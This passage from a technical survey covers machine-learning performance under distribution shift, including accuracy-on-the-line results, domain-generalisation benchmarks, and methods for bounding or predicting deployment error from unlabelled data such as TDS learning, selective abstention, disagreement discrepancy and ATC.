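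Larger models, longer training and more training data moved models along the line but rarely off it, so for these pairs of distributions, training risk almost determines the shift term. Pairs of models like f and g in the worked example, whose ranking by risk reverses between training and deployment, were rare on these benchmarks.

A developer still needs the values of a and b, and fitting them directly takes deployment labels for at least a few models. (There are also ways to estimate them from unlabelled data.)

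### Why a line might appear

Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose every image has a difficulty, every model has a skill s, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's average accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

After the probit transform, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of the model's skill s, so the two accuracies are linearly related. Harder images in the new test set lower the line. The explanation assumes that all models find the same images difficult, and Recht and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than the true cause.

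Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers when each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud of points. The shift rescales the clouds and moves them in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a given classifier relies on, so the move has a similarly small effect on all classifiers. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the line can disappear.

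The same theory predicts a weaker fit when a shift changes the relative spread of the features. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, analyse models that predict a number. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ, plus noise. Training inputs occupy only some directions in the feature space, and deployment inputs occupy others. A penalty on large weights makes the learner multiply the weights it finds by a factor c between 0 and 1. If θ lies entirely within the training directions, the learned weights are cθ and the squared-error risks are

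R_P = (1 − c)² × |θ|² + (training noise)

R_Q = (1 − c)² × |θ_Q|² + (deployment noise)

where θ_Q is the part of θ that lies in the deployment directions. Both risks depend on the penalty only through (1 − c)², so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. The line is also exact if one set of directions contains the other.

Without such a condition, lower training risk can come with higher deployment risk. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ − x₂. In training x₂ is always 0, and in deployment x₂ always equals x₁, so the correct answer is always 0. The learner fits the rule c × x₁, with a penalty that shrinks c towards 0. If x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both settings, the training risk is (1 − c)² and the deployment risk is c². Reducing the penalty moves c closer to 1, which lowers the training risk and raises the deployment risk.

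LeJeune and colleagues prove that, for classification, deployment error rises with training error as the regularisation penalty or the amount of data changes. They assume covariate shift, normally distributed inputs and some structure in how the features vary together, and their result holds in the limit of many features and examples. Even under these conditions, the curve relating the two errors can differ between types of training, so training accuracy is a reliable guide to deployment accuracy only within one family of models.

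### When the relation disappears or reverses

The tumour data are the clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks on these data, varying the random seed and training time. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the training hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The trend became much clearer when they added 24,000 classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another.

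Earlier studies could easily have missed these falling trends, which merged into a vertical band when Teney and colleagues kept only classifiers trained for the same length of time and put all ten networks on one plot. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where backgrounds are a misleading clue to the type of bird. In such cases, a developer who stops training when accuracy on the training distribution peaks will miss the best model for deployment.

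Both patterns can occur in the shape-and-colour problem. Models that differ in how well they recognise shapes will form a rising line, because that skill helps in both training and deployment. But if they differ in how much they rely on colour, the line will fall, because colour helps in training and misleads in deployment. The pattern therefore depends on how the researcher varied the models as well as on the two distributions.

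Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, accuracy on the two distributions rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every label, the correlation became negative. It was weaker but still positive for networks that did not fit all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early.

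A model can memorise a wrong label only by using features irrelevant to the task. Each such feature may have a tiny weight and do little harm on the training distribution, but a shift can move many of them in a harmful direction at once. Suppose a linear model's score for a positive case is at most 1, and the model gives 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.02 each. If the shift moves each feature by an average of 1 unit against the model, the score falls by about 2 and the prediction flips. If the moves are also independent with a standard deviation of 1, Sanyal and colleagues' theorem gives an error probability of at least 1 − e^(−12.5) for such cases. With only 50 irrelevant features, the score falls by about 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee of error.

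More training data can reduce accuracy under distribution shift, because a larger dataset with the same rate of label noise contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, extra data raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it on the shifted one.

### Training methods under equal conditions

If shortcuts cause much of the shift term, methods designed to remove them should reduce it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* using DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets that each contain several environments. They compared ordinary training on the pooled data with eight other methods, using the same networks and 20 random settings per method for each held-out environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

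How a developer picks among the 20 settings matters. The table compares picking by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments with picking by accuracy on labelled data from the test environment, which a developer would not normally have.

| Method | Average, chosen on training environments | Average, chosen on test environment | Coloured digits, chosen on training environments | Coloured digits, chosen on test environment |
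|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL (matches feature means and covariances) | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

No method that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any selection rule. Their ordinary training was also stronger than in earlier papers because they used larger networks, more varied versions of the training images and careful tuning. It exceeded the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison.

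Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for the shape-and-colour problem, and the coloured digits are an image version of it. IRM was almost 12 points better than ordinary training when labels from the test environment guided the choice of settings, but no better without them. Some IRM models had learned to rely less on colour, but selecting by accuracy on the training environments did not favour those models, because colour is useful there.

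In *WILDS*, CORAL, IRM and group DRO did not improve on ordinary training, except on the toxic-comment data. On the wildlife photographs, IRM scored 15.1 against 31.0 for ordinary training. On the toxic-comment data, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 56% to 70%. All the deployment groups in that dataset occur in the training data and the developer knows which they are, as group DRO requires.

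Later comparisons have mostly found that other methods improve little, if at all, on ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all recent methods on DomainBed. In a table in *PAPT++* (2026), eight older methods have average accuracies within 0.3 points of ordinary training's 68.9%. Ordinary training's accuracy falls by 16 points between the mildest and most severe of the table's five levels of shift, so the severity of the shift matters far more than the choice among these methods.

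In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) investigated why these methods fail. On coloured digits, most of the methods learned features that were invariant across the training environments but not in the test environment. On the tumour images, enforcing invariance made the features less useful at the unseen hospital.

IRM does much better when researchers build the environments to expose a particular shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted shortcuts into three text datasets in three ways each. They varied the shortcut's strength between two training environments and reversed the shortcut in deployment. IRM beat ordinary training in deployment by 7 to 58 points across all nine settings, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on the training distribution. The researchers trained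 only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, so the result may not extend to models trained in full.

Another experiment used a less artificial shortcut, actors' names in film reviews. In the training data, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. Each test review had three versions, one without a name, one with the name that matched its verdict and one with the other name.

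| Accuracy | Ordinary training | IRM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No name added | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Helpful name | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Misleading name | 0.574 | 0.671 |

A smaller shift term does not always mean a lower deployment risk. Switching from helpful to misleading names lowers accuracy by about 30 points with ordinary training and about 6 with IRM, but IRM is more accurate only when the name is misleading. If every deployment review contained one of the names, IRM would be the better choice only if the name were misleading in more than about 60% of reviews. Averaged over the test conditions, ordinary training scored 0.739 and IRM 0.704. IRM with a penalty one-tenth as strong scored 0.745 but was much more sensitive to misleading names than with the full penalty.

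### Whether success on one shift predicts success on another

Miller and colleagues' table covers 1,060 CIFAR-10 models but only one distribution shift. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that performs well under one shift also performs well under others.

Researchers fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each model learned from 32, 64 or 128 examples from one dataset. During training, the researchers repeatedly tested it on that dataset and seven others.

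Scores on different test sets tend to rise together because the model gets better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each score on a shifted test set from the score on the training distribution and kept the residual, which is how much better or worse the model did than predicted. They then correlated the residuals for each pair of shifted test sets.

Scores on different shifted test sets showed no general pattern of correlation. Scores on the same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. OPT with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset, scored 86.0% on one shifted test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. A good result on a single shifted test set is therefore weak evidence about performance under other shifts. The study covers only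 one task and very small fine-tuning sets, and some of the inconsistency may be noise, since OPT's scores fluctuated widely during training.

### Measured drops compared with the bounds

On the tumour images, some models' accuracy fell from 95% to about 50%, so a bound that adds the same allowance for every model has to add at least 45 points. Other models with the same training accuracy lost almost nothing, so the bound is at least 45 points too high for them.

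On ImageNet the losses were similar for all models, so a single allowance could in principle be fairly tight. The discrepancy bound is still loose because of λ. If we take the tested models as the hypothesis class, the best joint model errs on 17.1% of the original images and 27.8% of the new ones, so λ is about 45 points. The bound for that model is then

17.1 + 44.9 + discrepancy = 62.0% + discrepancy

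compared with a measured error rate of 27.8%. On CIFAR-10 the best network errs on 1.6% and 4.5%, so λ is only 6.1 points and the bound is 7.7% plus the discrepancy. The theory is much more informative when some model is nearly perfect on both distributions.

Miller and colleagues point out that such bounds can make deployment accuracy predictable only by showing that it is close to accuracy on the training distribution. In their experiments, deployment accuracy was often predictable even though it was far from training-distribution accuracy. The fitted line is more precise than any of these bounds, but it is not guaranteed to hold for a new model or a new shift.

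### When pretraining has already covered the new distribution

Most recent models learn from a large general dataset before they are trained on the benchmark's data, and that dataset may already include the benchmark's "new" distribution. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalisation ignores pretrained weights, and it treats them as a possible source of leaked information about the test environment.

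Pretraining may have reduced the measured drop in accuracy in DomainBed. Its PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.8% when photographs were the held-out environment and between 78% and 88% for the other three. Photographs may be easier to classify anyway, but the networks had also seen more than a million of them in pretraining. In the terms of the worked example, pretraining can move inputs from group C, which never occur in training, to group B, which are merely rare. A small measured drop is then weak evidence about accuracy on inputs missing from both the pretraining and training data.

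Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining varies by dataset. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better on satellite images from both distributions but stayed on the same line relating accuracy on the two as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageNet shows animals and objects from more angles than the wildlife cameras do, while satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without any CIFAR-10 training. These networks lost some accuracy on the re-collected images, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from harder images.

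When a model is trained on much of the web, it is hard to find out what its training data lacked. Boglioni and colleagues used two methods to check whether their test sets had been in the pretraining data, but most results were inconclusive.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* by starting from a model's errors. They took image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 in which a misleading cue seemed responsible, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene. They then generated ten new images for each cue and tested 15 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 85.5% of ordinary questions, 50.0% of those with generated images and 29.0% of the original 124, where guessing would give 40.7%.

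These gaps show that models from early 2025 still used shortcuts despite broad pretraining, but the way the test questions were selected exaggerates the size of the gaps. The researchers chose original questions that a similar model had failed, and kept a cue only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The 124 questions are about 0.2% of the 55,911 they started with. At that frequency, even a 56-point gap adds only about 0.1 points to the overall error rate, although the screening may have missed other cases. The shift term would be large only in a deployment where misleading cues are much more common.

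Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen on generated images with misleading cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions with kinds of cue it had not been trained on, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%.

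## Estimating or certifying deployment risk from unlabelled data

A developer about to deploy a model usually has the model, its labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. Some methods use these to prove an upper bound on deployment risk under stated assumptions. Others only predict the risk, and the evidence for trusting them is their accuracy on other shifts.

### Learners that can refuse

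The impossibility theorems concern learners that have to return a model whatever the data look like. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner refuse. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, then either accepts and returns a model f or rejects. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

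- Soundness: if the learner accepts, then R_Q(f) ≤ ε.
- Completeness: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could be sound by always rejecting. Soundness has to hold for every distribution of deployment inputs. In the basic version, some rule in the class labels every input correctly in both training and deployment. In the red-pixel example, if the class contains the XOR rule and every deployment photograph has a yellow pixel, a TDS learner has to reject, because either rule could be correct and no model can do well under both.

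If no rule in the class is perfect, soundness allows an error of ε plus a constant multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Even when the learner accepts, therefore, a developer still has to assume that λ is small.

In principle, the discrepancy bound already gives a TDS learner that rejects whenever the estimated discrepancy is large. This learner needs a reasonable number of examples, but all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for linear classifiers.

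### Matching moments

Klivans and colleagues replace the discrepancy with a test that is easier to compute. A moment of degree k is the average of a product of k features, such as x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃ (which has degree 3). The algorithm has two steps:

1. Compute the moments of the deployment inputs up to degree 2k, and reject if any of them is not close to the corresponding training moment.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels, coded as −1 and 1, and return the sign of p(x) as the prediction.

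The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of moments up to degree 2k. If these moments are the same for the training and deployment inputs, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the deployment inputs.

The correct rule is usually not a polynomial, so the theorem requires two polynomials that sandwich it, one never above the rule and the other never below it. The average squared gap between them must be small in training. That average is also a weighted sum of moments, so it is small in deployment too. The fitted polynomial is close to both polynomials in training, and therefore close to the correct rule in deployment.

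This test can accept shifts for which no bound based on the density ratio applies. Suppose a single feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, but takes only the values −√3, 0 and √3 in deployment, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The training distribution gives these three values zero probability, so the density ratio does not exist, but the two distributions have the same moments up to degree 5. A test that compares moments up to degree 4 therefore accepts the shift, while one that goes up to degree 6 rejects it, because the sixth moment is 15 in training and 9 in deployment.

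The number of moments rises steeply with the degree. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million up to degree 4 and about 350 billion up to degree 8.

### What certification costs for linear classifiers

Klivans and colleagues found faster algorithms than moment matching for some classes. In the table, d is the number of features, O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors.

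| Class | Training inputs | Perfect rule required? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Standardised and log-concave (a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the normal) | No | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Linear, any boundary | Normal | Yes | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Linear, any boundary | Normal, or uniform over strings of −1s and 1s | No | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform over strings of −1s and 1s | No | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

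For ε = 0.1, log(1/ε) is about 2.3 and 1/ε² is 100. If we ignore the hidden factors, the running time with 100 features would be about 40,000 steps in the second row and 10^200 in the third.

The algorithm in the second row first uses the training data to locate the boundary very precisely. Only inputs close to the boundary remain in doubt, so the algorithm then checks that few deployment inputs are that close. This fails if the boundary is so far from the centre that almost all training labels are the same, because the data then contain too little information about the boundary's direction. In that case the algorithm matches low-degree moments, with degree of order log(1/ε), which is enough to certify that almost all deployment inputs lie on the same side of the boundary as almost all training inputs.

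TDS learning can be much harder than ordinary learning. For convex sets and normally distributed inputs, ordinary learning takes time of order 2^√d, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε, while any TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

These theorems do not certify the image networks in the benchmarks, whose inputs do not follow such simple distributions. Completeness is also a weak requirement, since it allows a learner to reject every shift it detects, even harmless ones. Some of the algorithms do better, such as the one in the first row, which can accept any deployment distribution in the same standardised log-concave family.

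### Shift multiaccuracy

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, asks whether the classical bound contains an unnecessary term. If f has the lowest training risk in the class, which we can call opt, then the discrepancy theorem gives

R_Q(f) ≤ opt + λ + disc

where disc now holds f fixed and compares it with every other model in the class. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable, but the term opt turns out to be removable.

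The shift multiaccuracy error of a model f is

SMA(f) = max over h in H of { Pr_Q[f(x) ≠ h(x)] − R_P(h) }

This quantity is small if f disagrees with each model h on deployment inputs hardly more often than h is wrong in training. Computing it requires labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, but no deployment labels. Replacing Q with P gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error, MA(f), which comes from complexity theory and research on algorithmic fairness.

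Stavropoulos proves two inequalities:

SMA(f) ≤ MA(f) + disc

R_Q(f) ≤ SMA(f) + λ

For the upper bound, take any model h in the class. By the definition of MA, its disagreement with f in training is at most R_P(h) + MA(f), and this disagreement can rise by at most disc in deployment. For the lower bound, let h\* be the best joint model. As in the proof of the discrepancy bound, R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h\*) + Pr_Q[f ≠ h\*]. By the definition of SMA, the last term is at most R_P(h\*) + SMA(f), and the two risks of h\* add up to λ.

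Together the inequalities give R_Q(f) ≤ λ + disc + MA(f). Given enough data and a learner that tolerates noisy labels, a known training procedure makes MA(f) as small as we like, so the bound no longer includes opt. The older proof bounded the training disagreement between f and h\* by the sum of their training risks, but for a multiaccurate f the training risk of h\* is enough to bound it.

A model with a smaller bound can be less accurate. Suppose that nothing has shifted and that random noise flips 10% of the labels, so opt is 10% and λ is 20 points. The bound falls from 30% to 20%. But if the class also contains the exact opposite of its best model, a predictor with a multiaccuracy error of zero must differ from the best model on exactly 10% of cases. These cases can be chosen at random, in which case the predictor's true error rate is 18%, compared with 10% for the best model.

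Stavropoulos also redefines soundness for TDS learning as SMA(f) ≤ ε, so acceptance guarantees a deployment risk of at most λ + ε. This stronger version is provably at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels. For linear classifiers and normally distributed training inputs, the known algorithm takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), and any algorithm that uses the data only through averages, as gradient descent does, takes at least d^Ω(1/ε), where Ω hides a constant factor.

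### Abstaining on single inputs

Rejecting a whole deployment because of a few strange inputs is wasteful. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, instead let the model abstain on individual inputs, which is known as selective classification. In their PQ learning, the following must hold with high probability:

(share of training-type inputs on which the model abstains) + (share of deployment inputs that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε

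The Rejectron algorithm starts with a model f that fits the training data. It searches the model class for another model that agrees with f on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs. From then on, it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats these steps until it finds no more such models.

The correct rule is a candidate at every step. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that if f still made many mistakes on the remaining deployment inputs, Rejectron could have picked the correct rule and continued. Rejectron never rejects a training input, because the models it compares agree on all the training inputs.

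Abstaining reduces coverage, the share of deployment inputs that the model answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the abstention rate in deployment is at most the rate in training plus the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions. When groups A, B and C make up 40%, 50% and 10% of deployment, that distance is 50%, so the guaranteed coverage is about 50%. With enough data, the actual coverage could be about 90%, because group B occurs in training and Rejectron has to abstain only on group C. If every deployment photograph has a yellow pixel and the class contains the XOR rule, coverage falls to zero.

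The learner also needs more data. Apart from logarithmic factors, ε shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for a class of VC dimension d, compared with d/n when the distribution doesn't change. If d/n is 1%, ε is roughly 10% instead of 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable. The guarantee also assumes that the labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the class. If the best rule mislabels a fraction η of cases in both distributions, no learner can guarantee a total below the order of √η.

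Abstentions can be more frequent for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data under-represent some people, as in commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and often failed on dark-skinned faces. In such cases they recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, reduce the computation needed. Their Slice-and-Dice algorithm separates the inputs that f labels 0 from those it labels 1. Within each part, it trains classifiers to pick out inputs that clearly come from deployment, and abstains on those. The classifiers only have to avoid one kind of mistake, flagging a training-type input, so their task is probably easier than Rejectron's. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is equivalent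 to this kind of one-sided learning.

A developer may prefer to assign a fixed loss to each abstention. For this setting, Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give an algorithm whose guaranteed loss rises by that fixed loss times the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. If an abstention counts as a fifth of an error, a distance of 50% adds 10 percentage points to the guaranteed loss.

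### A bound that usually held

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give a bound that a developer can compute for a deep network. For the trained model f and any other model h, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(f, h) = Pr_Q[f(x) ≠ h(x)] − Pr_P[f(x) ≠ h(x)]

If h is the correct rule, disagreeing with h is the same as being wrong, so Δ(f, h) is exactly the shift term. The correct rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a "critic" h′ to agree with f on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct rule. With probability at least 1 − δ,

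R_Q(f) ≤ R_S(f) + Δ̂(f, h′) + √( (n_P + 4n_Q) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_P × n_Q) )

where S is now a held-out sample of n_P labelled training-type cases, n_Q is the number of deployment inputs, and Δ̂ is the discrepancy measured on these samples. With 10,000 of each and δ = 1%, the square root is 3.4 points. For the smallest test sets in their experiments, with 68 images, it is at least 18 points.

The bound has no λ because the assumption about the critic takes its place. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because the critic is trained to make f look bad, whereas the correct rule was not chosen for that purpose.

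The bound therefore depends heavily on which critics are allowed. In the worked example, if any function were allowed, one critic would disagree with f on all of group B and none of group A. The discrepancy would then be 50 points and the bound 54.8%, the same as from total variation. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear critics, which take as input either the network's internal features or its logits, the final scores it gives each class. They tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, with networks trained in several ways.

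| Version of the bound | Average distance from the true error | How often it held | How often it held for domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic uses all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic uses logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Logits, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 41.7% |

(The second and third columns exclude domain-adversarial networks.)

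Rosenfeld and Garg expected the failures in the last column. Domain-adversarial training makes the network represent training and deployment inputs similarly, which obscures the differences the critic needs to disagree with the classifier on deployment inputs while agreeing with it on training inputs.

The critic's training is also flawed. Counting disagreements gives no useful gradient, so researchers maximise a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, maximising the substitute can fail to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic. To maximise the discrepancy, such a critic should disagree with f on every input that is more common in deployment than in training. With ten classes, the substitute makes it disagree only on inputs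 that are at least 1.8 times as common. The estimated discrepancy is then too small, so the bound may be too low.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that corrects this. It gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But when they set δ to a small value, the bound still failed more often than δ allows under both losses, so the assumption about the critic is still needed with the new loss.

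### Predicting accuracy from confidence and agreement

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) predicts a network's error rate in deployment from how confident it is in each answer. Suppose a model gets 4.8% of held-out cases from the training distribution wrong. The developer finds the confidence level that 4.8% of all the held-out cases fall below. The predicted error rate is the share of deployment inputs that fall below the same level.

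In the worked example, ATC would be exactly right if 2% of group A and 30% of group B fell below the confidence threshold, because those are the groups' true error rates. Nothing guarantees this. If the model is confidently wrong on group B, ATC's error estimate is too low.

In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, ATC's predictions were 6.7 points from the true error on average, closer than Rosenfeld and Garg's own disagreement bound. But ATC underestimated the error in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points, and the gap grew as the true error rose. Rosenfeld and Garg also made ATC and similar methods more cautious, choosing the size of the adjustment on other datasets. On the held-out dataset, the adjusted predictions still fell short of the intended reliability and were less accurate on average than the disagreement bound.

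Agreement on the line, which Christina Baek and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses many models. When models' accuracies on the two distributions fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree often fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy. Suppose one pair of ImageNet networks agrees on 84% of the original images and 73.4% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 70% and 57.3%. After the probit transform, the line through these points has a slope of 0.94 and an intercept of −0.31. The line fitted earlier to measured accuracies has the same slope and intercept, so both lines give the same predictions.

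### How the predictors compare

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of these predictors, tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across models. A value of 1 means the method puts the models in the right order, and a negative value means it tends to reverse them.

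| Deployment data | ATC | Agreement on the line | Methods above 0.7, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Recht and colleagues' ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs, other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour images, another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
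| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

ATC exceeded 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20. Earlier papers most often tested such methods on artificial corruptions. Many do well there, although only four of the ten methods exceed 0.7 on corrupted ImageNet images. Agreement fails on the tumour images, where accuracies on the two distributions are not linearly related.

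Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on the worst groups to confident mistakes. In a dataset of celebrity portraits, blond men are rare in the training data, and networks that have learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classify these men as not blond. Few of these images fall below ATC's threshold. When the researchers split another dataset by object type, so that no misleading association defined the groups, the failure did not appear.

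A rank correlation measures how well a method orders models, not how close its predictions are to the true error. A method that always underestimated the error by 20 points could still have a rank correlation of 1. High values therefore support using these methods to choose between models, but not to decide whether the chosen model is safe enough to deploy.

### Replacing an old model

Developers often retrain a model after a shift, but the new model may do worse on the old population. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani et al., 2026) bounds this change in risk. In the paper's example, Hospital A's model is retrained on data from Hospital B's new scanners and must not get worse for Hospital A's patients.

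Let f₀ be the old model and f₁ the new one, with S a sample from the old distribution P and T a sample from the new distribution Q. The derivation moves from one model's risk to the other's in five steps:

R_P(f₀) → R_S(f₀) → R_T(f₀) → R_T(f₁) → R_Q(f₁) → R_P(f₁)

The total change is at most the sum of the sizes of the steps, which *TRACE* groups into four parts:

- The old model's sampling gap, from R_P(f₀) to R_S(f₀).
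- The new model's sampling gap, from R_T(f₁) to R_Q(f₁).
- Model change, from R_T(f₀) to R_T(f₁), which the average distance between the two models' outputs on the new inputs limits.
- Covariate shift, which combines the other two steps. Its estimate is the models' sensitivity to their inputs times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs.

The bound is loose, at between 34 and 131 times the true change in seven runs on artificial data. The proof of the covariate-shift part also has a gap, because it limits how fast the loss changes with the input for a fixed label, but neighbouring inputs can have different labels. In the example with odd and even numbers, a model that always answers 0 is insensitive to its input, so its penalty is zero. But if odd numbers are labelled 0 and even numbers 1, its risk is 0% on the odd numbers and 100% on the even ones.

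Anjidani and colleagues also used a simplified score to rank 20 networks that they had retrained on sketches by how much worse each had become on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The Wasserstein distance hardly varied between the networks, so the ranking came almost entirely from the model-change part of the score. A developer who still has labelled cases from the old population can measure the change in risk directly, so for them *TRACE* is useful mainly for suggesting a cause.

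### When only the labelling rule changes

Suppose groups A and B keep their training shares of 90% and 10%, but every correct label flips at deployment. The model's risk rises from 4.8% to 95.2%. The flip doesn't change the labelled training data, the model or the unlabelled deployment inputs, so no calculation based on them can reveal it.

| Method | Result after every label flips |
|---|---|
| TDS learning | Accepts, as completeness requires |
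| Abstaining learners | Abstain on almost nothing |
| Disagreement bound | About 4.8% plus an allowance for sampling |
| ATC | Predicts about 4.8% |
| Agreement on the line | Predicts about 4.8% |

This case does not contradict the theorems, because their assumptions fail here. No model does well under both rules, so λ is 100 points and the TDS guarantee is vacuous, but the learner still accepts.

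*TRACE* is a partial exception, because the new model learns from deployment labels. After a flip, the new model's outputs would be nearly the opposite of the old model's, and the model-change part would be large. But *TRACE* assumes the rule has stayed the same, and Anjidani and colleagues interpret a large model-change part as a sign of unstable training, so a developer following their advice would look for the wrong cause.

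A few deployment labels are enough to detect a change this large. If the model got three randomly chosen cases wrong in a row, the flip would be the obvious explanation, because at an error rate of 4.8% that would happen only about once in 9,000 attempts. Smaller changes take more labels to detect. If only group B's error rate rises, from 30% to 50%, overall risk rises from 4.8% to 6.8%, and estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes about 600 labelled cases.

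## Language models and agents, whose training and actions change the distribution

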